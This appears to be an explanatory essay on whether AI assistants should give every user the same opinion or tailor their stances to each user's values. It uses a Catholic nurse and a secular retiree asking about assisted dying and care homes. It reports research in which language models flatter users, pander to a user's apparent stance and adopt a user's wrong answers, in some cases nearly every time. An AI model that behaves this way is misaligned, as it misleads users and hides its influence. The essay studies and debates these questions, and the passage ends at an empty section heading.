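# Should an AI assistant give every user the same opinion, or fit its opinions to each user?

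## The question: should an assistant's opinions depend on who is asking?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People use these programs to look things up and get work done, but also ask them what to think, including about politics. Polls put the share of US adults who have used AI for information about elections at between 8% and 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

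Unlike a priest, who brings one set of views to a few hundred people, an AI assistant serves millions of users who disagree with one another, and its developer can choose whether they all get the same opinion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated in an interview that the company would be open to adjusting answers for different users or countries (Axios, *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, January 2024). In *The power of personalized AI* (2025), OpenAI was more definite, writing that two people's customized versions of ChatGPT may respond very differently "by design", although the default should take an objective point of view. Anthropic, in an early account of how it shapes Claude's character, rejected three options (adopting whatever views the model encounters, holding strongly to a single set, and pretending to have none) and chose to have the model be honest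 about its leanings, even with users who disagree. None of these statements settles what an assistant should tell two people who ask the same question but hold different views on it.

### A nurse, a retiree and two questions

Suppose a Catholic nurse and a secular retiree both live in Manchester and use the same assistant. Each asks it "Should assisted dying be legal?" and later "Should I move my mother into a care home?" The nurse opposes assisted dying and thinks children owe their parents care at home. The retiree favours assisted dying and puts his own and his mother's independence first. To make the cases comparable, suppose both mothers are frail, live alone and have fallen twice since the spring.

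The public question is still unsettled in England. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to allow assisted dying by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, Associated Press). The bill would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for help to die, subject to the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. The government stayed neutral and MPs voted by conscience. An almost identical bill had passed by 23 votes the year before, so people who have heard the arguments at length still split almost evenly.

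An assistant's developer could adopt any of four policies. The table gives one possible set of replies under each.

| Policy | "Should assisted dying be legal?" | "Should I move my mother into a care home?" |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for everyone | Both read: yes, with strict safeguards. (It could equally be no, so long as both read it.) | Both read: try daily carers first, and choose a home if she falls again. |
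| Verdict fitted to each | The nurse reads: no, the law should protect patients from pressure. The retiree reads: yes, a dying person should be free to choose. | The nurse reads: keep her at home with paid help. The retiree reads: find a good home now. |
| No verdict | Both read the main arguments on each side, without a conclusion. | Both read the options, the costs and some questions to put to their mothers. |
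| Verdict from a viewpoint the user selects | Each picks a viewpoint, such as Catholic or secular liberal, and reads a verdict under that label. | Each picks a viewpoint, such as family duty or personal independence, and reads advice under that label. |

The first row is the simplest case of *stance invariance*, the norm that an assistant's stance on a question should not depend on who is asking. A *stance* is the position a reply takes or favours on a contested question, whether stated outright or conveyed by emphasis. The second row is *tailoring*, in which the stance itself changes to fit the user. An assistant could easily find material for either of the opposed replies. Catholic bishops raised concerns about palliative care, coercion and freedom of conscience, according to The Catholic Herald's *House of Commons rejects assisted suicide Bill*, while Humanists UK's *Assisted dying* (2021)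 argues for assisted dying on grounds of individual choice and dignity.

Withholding the verdict is *reticence*, the practice of explaining contested questions without volunteering a personal opinion on them. Anthropic asks something like this of Claude, which should avoid giving users political opinions they did not ask for. Reticence satisfies stance invariance as long as the explanation has the same balance for everyone. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, defends the fourth policy. It contrasts an open menu of viewpoints with an assistant that quietly reads the user's history and argues accordingly. With the menu, the reply depends on which viewpoint the user picks, and the nurse can pick the secular one to learn what the other side thinks.

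### The parts of a reply

Five things in a reply could change with the user: the facts, the tone and language, which considerations come first, the recommendation, and the verdict. The verdict is the assistant's answer to the question for everybody ("the law should change"), while the recommendation is its advice to this user ("book a trial stay before you decide").

Nobody in this debate argues that the facts should change with the user, so the nurse and the retiree should both be told that the vote was 286 to 270. Nobody objects in principle to changing tone or language either. The assistant can use clinical vocabulary with the nurse and plain words with the retiree, or answer either of them in Polish. ChatGPT lets users choose among "personalities" such as Friendly, Candid and Cynical, and OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* describes these as settings that guide only how the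 program communicates. Most of the company's sample answers fit that description. For example, the answer to whether ants farm fungi is yes in every personality. But some answers to looser questions differ in substance. On whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default style's answer begins "Technically… maybe" and the Candid one "not really". For a quick tip before a presentation, the default recommends a slow breath and eye contact, while the Efficient style recommends settling on one core message. The difference matters little on a question about raccoons, but if an answer on assisted dying went from "maybe" to "not really", a style setting would have changed the assistant's stance.

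Kelley and Riedl (2026) make the same distinction in more technical terms in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. *Affective alignment* covers tone, empathy and rapport, and *epistemic alignment* covers whether a model adopts the user's beliefs and gives up its position under pressure. They write that personalization should ideally change only affective alignment and not the model's accuracy, whatever the user believes. This is easy to accept when a question has a factual answer, but it is harder to say what accuracy requires when the retiree asks whether the law should change.

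The order in which a reply presents considerations can affect the stance it conveys. In *Comment*, Mullock (2026), a professor of health law who wrote after the vote, sets out several points that a reply could put first. They include the dying person's autonomy and the worry that a request may not be free if the patient cannot reliably get good palliative care, or fears becoming a burden because social care is inadequate. She also raises practical gaps in the bill, such as who would provide the service and where. A reply that opens with autonomy and reaches palliative care in its fifth paragraph leans the opposite way from one with the same paragraphs in reverse order, even if every sentence is true and neither reply states a verdict. Some choices of wording are also part of the stance rather than the tone. In *About 6 in 10 Americans don't have moral objections*, Leppert (2026) explains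 for the Pew Research Center that groups that oppose the practice now often use "physician-assisted suicide", while advocates prefer "death with dignity".

For a lean of this sort, which shows in selection and emphasis, the usual word is *slant*. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, list four ways in which a reply can favour a side:

- it treats one position as the only defensible one and ignores the trade-offs;
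- it uses loaded contrasts, or hedges one side's claims more than the other's;
- it leaves out one side's facts or arguments;
- it passes moral judgement beyond what the evidence supports.

An assistant can do the second and third without telling the nurse or the retiree what it favours. CITP traced the slant in ChatGPT's answers about the 2026 midterm elections to emphasis rather than outright advice. The dispute is over whether the order of considerations, the recommendation and the verdict may depend on the user, so a rule about verdicts alone would miss much of it.

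### Different circumstances, same stance

An assistant can give two users different answers without changing its opinions. Suppose the retiree emigrates to New York, and both he and the nurse ask whether a doctor may legally help a terminally ill patient to die. New York recently legalised this, as Leppert notes, but England has not, so the correct answers differ. Or suppose both ask whether their mothers should move into a care home. The nurse's mother has dementia and wanders at night, while the retiree's mother only needs help with shopping. The assistant could tell the nurse yes and the retiree not yet, based on the same view about when living at home stops being safe.

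Even on a question of law, an assistant can hold the same stance and give different answers for different countries. It might favour legalizing assisted dying only where dying people can count on good palliative care, and so answer yes for one country and no for another.

A simple test is to keep the circumstances the same and change who is asking. Suppose the nurse asks about the retiree's mother, or about New York. If the assistant's recommendation or verdict changes only because a Catholic is asking, its stance has changed.

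The test is hard to apply when a user's values seem to be one of their circumstances. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a description of ChatGPT's newer memory system, gives the example of a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and gets vegetarian ones. ChatGPT can do this without taking a stance on the ethics of meat. The nurse's belief that children should care for their parents at home is harder to classify. It bears on her choice much as the size of her spare room does, because she has to live with the decision. But it is also a moral view, and an adviser might think it mistaken or too hard on her.

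One option is a *conditional opinion*, a judgement of the form "given that you value X, Y is the better choice". An assistant could tell both users that someone who puts care within the family first should try paid help at home, and someone who puts independence first should look at care homes. The nurse and the retiree would then act differently on the same advice. This works well for the care home question but less well for the public one, where the nurse would learn nothing from "given that you think assisted dying is wrong and the law should forbid it, the law should forbid it".

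### Questions with and without a correct answer

How much this matters depends on the kind of question. A question of fact has the same answer whoever asks it, even when nobody is sure what the answer is. Pylas reports that Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, said in the Commons debate that when he has to judge whether a patient has six months to live, he is wrong as often as he is right. An assistant should report that kind of doubt in the same way to everyone. If it tells the nurse that such forecasts are reliable and the retiree that they are not, it has misled at least one of them.

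That argument is weaker for three other kinds of question: matters of taste, such as whether the yellow dining room in the care home is ugly; contested moral and political questions, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying; and personal choices, where users ask what to do with their own lives. Arguably, no answer to these questions is true for everyone, so two people could get opposite replies without either being told something false. (Whether "ugly" and "wrong" can be true for everyone is a question for theories of taste and moral language.) If so, consistency on these questions needs a different justification.

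The three cases differ in what is at stake. Hardly anyone minds if an assistant tells one user it likes the yellow room and tells another it doesn't, though a user who found out might stop asking for its opinion. With assisted dying, the nurse and the retiree will live under the same law, and both can vote on who makes it. The care home decision is mostly the user's business, but it is also very much the mother's, and she is not in the conversation.

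Real questions often mix values and facts. "Should assisted dying be legal?" includes factual questions, such as whether relatives have pressured patients in countries that allow it. Even an assistant that fitted its opinion to each user should give every user the same account of that evidence.

### Four routes from the user to the reply

An assistant can fit a reply to someone only if it has information about that person. *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that either the user or the platform can initiate this adaptation, which can draw on data the user provides or the system infers. Four routes matter for opinions.

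The most direct is a *stated opinion*. The retiree writes that the September vote was a disgrace, then asks whether assisted dying should be legal.

An *identity cue* is information about the user that doesn't include their opinion on the question. The nurse, for example, mentions that she is Catholic because she wants a care home with a chapel. As Fu and colleagues point out, a model that shifts its stance on such a cue must first infer what that kind of person believes, and then move towards that belief. The inference can easily be wrong. In a Pew survey of 8,937 US adults in May 2025, which Leppert reports, 40% of Catholics called it morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help and 59% did not, although Catholic doctrine forbids it. The survey asked about morality, not the law, and Catholics in Manchester may differ from those in the United States. Still, on those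 figures, an assistant that assumed a Catholic user was opposed would be wrong more often than right. This nurse is opposed, but the assistant could not know that from the cue.

*Custom instructions* are a note that the user writes for the assistant, which applies to every new conversation until the user changes it. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that users include their job, preferred tone and the kind of output they want. The nurse might write "I work nights, keep it short", which has no bearing on assisted dying. If she also writes "answer moral questions from a Catholic point of view", she has openly chosen a viewpoint.

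*Memory* carries information from earlier conversations into later replies. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly kept what users asked it to keep. OpenAI says that since April 2025 a background process has also compiled memories from past chats without being asked, and that the company began to release a much more capable version in June 2026. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. So if the retiree asked in July for help with a letter urging his MP to back the bill, ChatGPT may draw on that conversation when he asks his question in November. It may list its sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Even with memory off, models can often still see a user's full name and approximate location, CITP notes.

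The routes overlap, since a memory may contain a stated opinion or only an identity cue. They differ morally in how much the user knows. The retiree who states his opinion can at least suspect that the reply bends towards it, but he has no such warning about a letter he has forgotten. Developers can write rules about this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, allows context or a user's history to override the lowest tier of rules, "guidelines", without an explicit request. In ChatGPT, personalization may not override anything above that tier. Under such a scheme, whether the letter from July may affect the verdict in November depends on which tier the developer chooses for its rule about opinions.

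### Personalization, tailoring and sycophancy

*Personalization* is any adaptation of replies to a particular user, including the vegetarian recipes and the nurse's clinical vocabulary. Tailoring is the only kind of personalization that changes the stance, so a person can consistently reject tailoring and welcome the other kinds.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user because it pleases them rather than because it is warranted. *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that it is more than politeness. A program can be sycophantic without wanting to be liked. The usual explanation, according to Kelley and Riedl, is that developers train models on human ratings of their replies, and this training favours replies that agree with the rater.

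An assistant can be sycophantic without tailoring its opinions, for example by praising every user's care-home plan as wise and loving while its stance on care homes stays the same. Whether tailoring is always sycophantic is more contentious. Fu and colleagues define sycophancy as any tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of a neutral or objective one, and by that definition the fitted verdicts in the table are sycophantic. Defenders of tailoring would object that the retiree's values are a good reason to advise him differently from the nurse, whether or not he enjoys the advice. Advice that fits his values may also differ from what he wants to hear. Suppose he has set his heart on a care home, but his mother wants to stay where she is, so his commitment to independence counts against the move. An assistant that fits its advice to his values will tell him so, while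 a sycophantic one will not. When his values and wishes agree, both assistants will give the same reply, and nobody could tell from the text which kind wrote it.

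## The case for giving everyone the same opinion

If nobody can tell from a reply whether an assistant is advising a user or flattering him, a developer can avoid the problem by having the assistant give every user the same opinion. On any contested question, the assistant should take the same stance whoever is asking, provided it has the same evidence and arguments. Without that condition, the rule would stop the assistant from ever changing its mind. Users can change its stance by adding evidence or an argument, but not by being Catholic or by making plain what they already think.

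Researchers can measure something close to this for factual claims. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, define pandering as support for a claim that tracks the user's apparent stance, beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. For each claim they fit the line

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(v)$$

where *v* is how confident the user's message sounds that the claim is true, *c* is how confident the reply sounds, and logit(*p*) is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The term α absorbs how plausible the claim is to begin with. The Pander Score is the average slope β times 100, so a score of 20 means that replies move about a fifth as far as the user's stance does.

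A stance-invariant assistant would score zero. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation, so developers can apparently meet the norm on factual questions. However, its score rose to 19 when users set tasks that assumed the claim was true. The formula requires agreed odds, which don't exist for a claim like "Assisted dying should be legal", but a tester can still vary the user's attitude and check whether the reply changes.

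An assistant that gives everyone the same opinion can still adapt its tone. If it favours legal assisted dying, it can say so gently to the nurse and bluntly to the retiree. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, a summary of their work on the ethics of sycophancy, do not count tact or an adapted style as sycophantic, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) exempts warmth and genuine agreement.

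The assistant can also vary its examples, using a hospice ward for the nurse and a man much like himself for the retiree. But the choice of examples can slant a reply, and Anthropic counts selective emphasis among the ways to deceive. A reasonable limit is that if the two users swapped replies, each would still get the same idea of what the assistant favours and how strongly.

### The traveller

Anthropic has defended a version of this norm since 2024, when it rejected the alternatives in *Claude's Character*. The company argued that adopting the views of whoever the model is talking to is "pandering and insincere", that "middle" views are still a single political outlook, and that a model trained to deny having opinions would seem more objective than it is. It left open whether models should have one coherent character or be more customizable.

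Amanda Askell, the researcher in charge of Claude's character, explained the idea in a December 2024 interview with The New York Times by comparing Claude to "a highly liked, respected traveler". She said that Claude has to deal with people around the world without taking on their values (quoted in New Savanna's *Is this why I like Claude 3.5?*, 2024). *How Anthropic Builds Claude's Personality* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports a later version, in which the traveller can "adjust to local customs and the person they're talking to without pandering to them".

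A traveller can adopt local manners, such as taking her shoes off at the door, without changing her convictions. The comparison is less helpful on what she should say when her hosts ask what she thinks of their laws. A good guest might tell them, or might be reticent and change the subject. So the comparison counts against tailoring opinions to each user, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should give everyone the same opinion or give no opinion.

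### An argument and an identity

Suppose the assistant thinks assisted dying should be legal with strict safeguards, including a requirement that the patient is expected to die within six months. The nurse objects that doctors can't predict this reliably, and cites the surgeon who told the Commons he is wrong as often as he is right. She argues that a safeguard that fails that often isn't strict. The assistant might find this convincing and revise its view. It would still support changing the law, but not making eligibility depend on a prediction, so it would think MPs were right to reject this particular bill.

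The norm allows the revision, provided that the argument counts equally for everyone. At a minimum, the retiree should get the same revised opinion if he pastes in the same argument from a newspaper. On a stronger reading, the assistant should have weighed the nurse's point before she wrote if it knew about the debate in Parliament, where the point had already come up. If her message changes its opinion a lot, either its default opinion was badly thought out and the developer should correct it for all users, or the assistant changed its opinion because of who she is rather than what she argued. Botas and colleagues deal with the same problem by choosing claims on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't.

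People mostly bring arguments for their own side. An assistant that changes its opinion whenever it hears a good argument will end up telling the nurse "no" and the retiree "yes", just as if it had tailored its opinion to each of them. To avoid this, it has to weigh each argument against the ones the user left out.

Now suppose the nurse offers no argument. She says only that she is a Catholic nurse and asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Nothing in her message bears on the answer, so a shift towards "no" could only come from a guess about what Catholics believe or want to hear. Under the norm, the assistant should give her the same opinion it gives everyone.

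Her job complicates this slightly. As Botas and colleagues point out, a patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis isn't being sycophantic, because the doctor's word is evidence. If the nurse reports that patients on her ward often ask to die when their pain relief fails, and withdraw the request once it works, the assistant should take that into account, as it should if a secular nurse reports it. The assistant can't infer this from the word "nurse" alone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a standard that fits both cases: whether a model should revise its answer depends on the support it has at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right.

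### When users compare replies

Suppose the nurse and the retiree are neighbours and compare the answers on their phones. If the assistant fits its opinions to each user, it will have told her that the law should not change and him that it should. Both would probably conclude that it had told them what they wanted to hear.

The argument from publicity rests on two premises: an adviser shouldn't influence people by a method that would stop working, or that they would resent, once they understood it, and fitting verdicts to each user is such a method. If both are true, an assistant shouldn't fit its verdicts, even if no two users ever compare answers. Anthropic has a similar test for manipulation. It treats it as a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out.

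Suspecting that an assistant fits its opinions to each user can do damage even if users never compare answers. Eisikovits and Turner write that people dealing with a sycophant never quite know whether their ideas are any good or their jokes are funny, and that this doubt spoils the exchange.

The argument is strong against hidden tailoring and much weaker against tailoring that the assistant announces. If both replies had begun "Going by what you've told me you value", the neighbours would have had little reason to be indignant. Defenders of uniform opinions can answer that a notice on a settings page is less effective than a label on the reply, and that a verdict such as "the law should change" isn't worded as a judgment for one particular user. Both points are true, but they show that tailored opinions need better labels, not that everyone must get the same opinion.

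### Flattery that looks like advice

If an assistant recommends a care home to a retiree whose values and wishes both favour one, outsiders can't tell whether the advice is honest or flattery. The developer also has a reason to allow flattery, because it profits when users like the replies. A tester can easily check a ban on fitting opinions to users by asking the same question as different users and comparing the replies. On this argument, a firm rule protects users better than an instruction to fit opinions only when there is good reason to.

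The premise about profit has wide support. According to *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026), companies choose to make their chatbots sycophantic for commercial reasons. In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, Joshi (2024) imagines asking her assistant whether God exists, and remarks that it has a business incentive to give the answer she paid for. Eisikovits and Turner attribute sycophancy more to training data and human raters, but also note that people keep using a chatbot that agrees with them.

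Case-by-case judgement is harder on questions of value. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* sets three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic: the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and the reply loses some epistemic integrity as a result. A tester can observe the first two and, on a question of fact, can often check for the third by comparing the reply with the right answer. Assisted dying has no agreed answer, so it remains in dispute whether the assistant gave up its independent judgement or sensibly took account of the nurse's values.

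Looking for a motive inside the model may not settle the question either. Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and told four models either that the user would see their reply or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the wrong answer about equally often in both cases. If they had recognised the answer was wrong and followed it only to please the user, they should have done so less often when the user would not see the reply. Some philosophers avoid talk of motives. Eisikovits and Turner use "sycophantic" to describe a pattern of behaviour. Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, asks whether training on many people's preferences can give a system that is not an agent a collective epistemic vice, meaning a bad habit of thought.

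A firm rule has a drawback, though, and the same experiments give some idea of its size. On questions of fact, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet's rose to 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Telling a model to resist the user made it less likely to change its answer in either case. So training an assistant to keep its opinion when users disagree may also make it slow to accept good arguments, which the norm is supposed to allow.

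Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it makes exceptions where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Fitting opinions to users is plausibly a case where judgement may not be robust enough, but Anthropic has not put it on its short list of things Claude must never do.

### What the public can inspect

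Giving everyone the same opinion makes it easier to hold an assistant accountable. Any opinion it gives may be mistaken, and outsiders can only help correct a mistake they can see. A journalist with one account can find and criticize an opinion that everyone gets, but if the opinion depends on the user, she sees only the one given to her.

Critics have already used the access they have. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) objected that Anthropic's new constitution never explicitly mentions human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Pourdavood's *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* compared a Claude model's answers to 55 World Values Survey items with data from 90 countries. An independent researcher could do this alone, and the results would have meant much less if the model gave every user different answers.

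Checking personalized replies takes far more work than checking uniform ones. CITP notes that audits of political answers typically ignore personalization. To account for it in just one product and one election, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms and had each of them ask the same questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Joshi adds that people tell their assistants intimate things, so a regulator auditing these conversations would run into serious privacy problems.

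A developer could reply that outsiders should inspect the policy rather than individual answers. It could publish its rules for fitting opinions and let testers try them on invented users. The Oxford comment was about a published document, and critics could read a published tailoring policy in the same way. Eisikovits and Turner propose that companies run and publish audits for sycophancy, which could include such tests. But invented users lack the years of conversations that real users have, and a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. So accountability favours a single stance for now, mainly because the alternative is hard to check. Better auditing methods would weaken this argument.

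### Equal treatment

A public library or a doctor's surgery should treat two people differently only if there is a relevant difference between them. The argument from equal treatment applies the same standard to an assistant that serves the general public. The nurse's religion has no bearing on whether England should change its law, so it is no reason for the assistant to give her a different opinion from the one it gives the retiree.

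Tailoring can also narrow what people hear. An assistant that assumes a Catholic user asking about abortion wants Catholic arguments will lead with the sanctity of life and may never get to the case for abortion rights. She then gets a poorer account of the debate than other users do because of her religion. The assistant may also have guessed her view wrongly, as the Pew survey of US Catholics suggests.

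The usual reply is that equal treatment doesn't require identical treatment, since a tailor who cuts each suit to the customer's measurements treats all his customers equally. This seems right for the care home, where an assistant that ignored both users' values would treat them equally badly. It works less well for assisted dying, where the question is what law should bind them both. Equal treatment is therefore a much stronger reason to give everyone the same opinion on public questions than on private ones. Even on public questions, an assistant that withheld its opinion from everyone would treat them just as equally.

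### A view that is not an echo

People often ask for an opinion to compare with their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a formal account of what goes wrong when they hear their own view repeated instead.

Suppose the retiree suspects that old people settle quickly into care homes, and asks the assistant for cases. If it draws on all the cases it knows, some will fit his hunch and some won't, and with enough of them he will get closer to the truth. If it picks cases that match the hunch, he will grow surer with each one while learning nothing about care homes. In symbols, the first assistant draws its data *d* from *p*(*d* | true process) and the second from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), where *h*\* is the user's own hypothesis. Starting from what users already know, *d*₀, and adding one piece of data *d*₁ of the second kind, Batista and Griffiths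 show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The average belief, taken over the hypotheses users might bring and the data they get back, ends up where it started, but each individual becomes more confident. This happens even to someone who reasons perfectly, as long as they assume the assistant's cases are a fair sample.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. About 30% succeeded when the AI showed them examples chosen without regard to their guess, compared with 14% when it chose examples that contradicted the guess and 6% with an ordinary OpenAI model. So an AI seems to help people more when it ignores their views than when it deliberately contradicts them.

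This applies only partly to assisted dying, where there may be no true answer to get closer to. But if the assistant would have said "no" to anyone it took for a Catholic, its "no" gives the nurse no information about assisted dying, however reassuring she finds it. Joshi calls the result of such agreement "a filter bubble of one". Eisikovits and Turner argue that people who constantly hear how insightful they are lose sight of their own weaknesses. They also draw on Aristotle, who held that true friendship needs trust and equality. A sycophant offers neither, since he hides the truth and doesn't act as an equal.

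If the assistant tells everyone "yes", the retiree still hears his own opinion back. But he would have heard it whatever he believed, so the agreement is some evidence for his view. How strong that evidence is depends on where the assistant's stance came from. A uniform opinion doesn't depend on the user, but it may simply repeat the developer's prejudices to everyone.

### One opinion for a billion people

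The main objection to giving everyone the same opinion is that it dangerously concentrates influence over as many as a billion people, while variety among opinions protects a democracy. Suppose ten million voters ask an assistant about assisted dying before a referendum, and its reply persuades one in a hundred of them to vote "yes". One company's product would then have moved 100,000 votes in the same direction. Replies fitted to each user might harden opinions on both sides, but they would have less effect on the total.

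Anthropic opposes adopting users' views, but it also worries about an assistant spreading its own. Its constitution says that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and warns against "a homogenization of views".

One reply is that users can choose among several assistants. CivAI's *AI Opinions* shows 20 leading models giving different answers to the same ethical and political questions, and the same-opinion rule applies to each assistant separately, so it doesn't require them to agree. This helps only as long as people use different assistants and those assistants' leanings differ.

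A better reply is that tailoring leaves the developer with at least as much power. A company that can vary the stance by user can do so for its own purposes, such as pressing one side of a referendum only on undecided voters, and few people would notice. A uniform stance at least makes the company's influence visible, but it would still shift the 100,000 votes, and the count might be over before critics persuaded the company to change anything.

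The remaining reply is that the assistant should use its influence less. The norm doesn't require it to have an opinion on every question, or to press one on people who didn't ask. It can give its reasons, say how unsure it is and point out that the Commons split almost evenly. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. This seems the right answer to the objection, but the more seriously defenders of a single opinion take the danger, the fewer opinions their assistant should volunteer on matters that people settle by voting. The objection is much weaker in the care home case, because a thousand families taking similar advice wouldn't decide an election.

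### Whose opinion would it be?

Stance invariance requires a developer to choose one stance for all users but doesn't provide a way to choose it. The blogger guive, in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, argues that a model picks up a whole cultural background from the phrasing of its training documents, and that Claude has become "an idealized version of a liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley". Pourdavood argues more cautiously that models may reflect the culture of the particular groups who write their constitutions.

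Asking the public doesn't remove the difficulty. CivAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both surveyed the public on what values AI should have, and that people disagreed significantly on many important questions. Anthropic concedes that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions, and aims for value judgements that a wide range of people "can feel reasonably comfortable with". That standard works for honesty and kindness, but it is hard to see which verdict on assisted dying would meet it after so close a vote.

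Defenders of invariance can fairly answer that tailoring has the same problem in a less visible form. Someone has to decide which of the nurse's values count, what they imply for the law, and which views are too ugly to tailor opinions to. Those decisions also come from the developer's staff and their culture, and users never see them. But this only shows that both policies need a legitimate source for their values. If the nurse finds the Berkeley worker's advice about her mother foreign to everything she believes, it will help her little to know that the retiree got the same advice.

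## The case for fitting opinions to each user's values

People who favour fitting opinions to users start from the nurse's complaint. She asked what to do about her own mother and will have to live with the result, so they want the assistant to act as her adviser. They argue that advice based on values she rejects is bad advice for her, even if many other people get the same advice.

### The adviser and the client

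Advisers apply their knowledge to aims that their clients choose. A solicitor who draws up a will asks the client who should inherit. She may warn that a bequest will start a family quarrel, but she doesn't choose the heirs according to her own preferences. Similarly, a vegetarian can help a friend choose a steak restaurant.

Medicine has the most developed account of this relationship. In *shared decision making*, the doctor knows the treatments, the patient knows what matters to them, and they choose together. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's 1992 paper *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* describes four ways of dividing the work. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best, and an informative one states the facts and carries out the patient's choice. An interpretive doctor helps patients work out what they value and which treatment serves it. A deliberative doctor also discusses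 with them which health-related values are worth having.

An assistant that fits its recommendation to the nurse's values resembles the interpretive doctor. But the Emanuels preferred the deliberative doctor, so medicine doesn't clearly support leaving a client's values unchallenged.

Doctors also recommend treatments they would not choose for themselves. In 2011 Peter Ubel and colleagues published a survey of US doctors, *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*. One scenario offered two operations for colon cancer, and the one with the higher death rate avoided complications such as a colostomy. About 38% of the doctors who imagined being the patient chose the deadlier operation, but only about 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. So equally informed experts can give different answers to "What would you do?" and "What should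 I do?" The survey doesn't show that doctors fit advice to their patients' values, because the patient was imaginary and the change of role was enough to produce the gap.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares generic AI advisers, which apply one creed to everybody, with personalized ones, which help users decide by their own values. A user has little reason to pick a Calvinist or utilitarian adviser unless they already lean that way. General remarks about autonomy or beneficence also leave something out when a user is deciding how to care for their own dying parent. Finally, a generic adviser cannot adapt when a user's views change. It can only keep arguing for its creed as firmly as before.

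These points count more against a Calvinist chatbot than against an assistant that gives everyone the same opinion, because that assistant can hold several values at once and revise its view when it hears a good argument. The point about particular lives is harder to answer. Lang borrows the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are "on a par" and the person has to make one worth choosing by committing to it. If the nurse faces such a choice, an assistant that names one option as best for everyone has misunderstood her problem. An adviser who knows her can tell her that the choice is hard, remind her of commitments she has made and describe what each option would mean in her own home.

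The analogy works better for recommendations than for verdicts. A doctor can properly recommend different treatments to two patients with the same disease, but if both ask her whether Parliament should legalize assisted dying, people wouldn't expect her to tell one yes and the other no.

### A company's standing

On public questions, defenders of fitted opinions rely more on an argument about authority. Thoughtful people disagree about assisted dying, and nobody has authorized an AI company to settle it for them. The nurse can vote against her MP, but she has no vote on the employee who decides her assistant's opinions. If the assistant reasons from her values, the company isn't imposing its own morality on her.

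Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, say that asking which values a model should have also means asking whose values it should have. They define alignment as steering a model towards human values, goals or preferences. They write that it has mostly relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines from a few developers and researchers, and they call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

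In its essay on personalized AI, OpenAI argues that just as democracy honours differences of opinion, "democratic AI models like ChatGPT should do so as well". It describes ChatGPT as a tool that users direct, and says that the tool's purpose is not to express a particular opinion or tell people what to think. OpenAI also publishes its rules so that people can tell whether a reply they dislike is a bug or a deliberate choice.

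The essay supports fitted opinions less than it seems to. Its examples are a scientist who wants a lab assistant and a person who wants a supportive tone while caring for an elderly relative, and neither needs the assistant to change its opinions. The comparison with democracy is also loose. In a democracy, the nurse and the retiree can argue and vote, but officials don't tell each of them that they are right. The retiree can also learn from a published rulebook how ChatGPT generally behaves, but he can't learn why it gave him this answer.

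Many questions have no neutral answer, which is a partial reply to a critic who might say that a company with no standing to press its morality on people can simply keep quiet. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an earlier OpenAI system that put Western and American customs first when researchers asked it what a wedding looks like. Any description of a wedding has to start with some culture's customs. That is a good reason to ask a user in Lagos or Jaipur which kind of wedding she means, but a weaker reason for fitting verdicts on assisted dying to each user, since an assistant can set out both sides and stop.

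### Three kinds of pluralism

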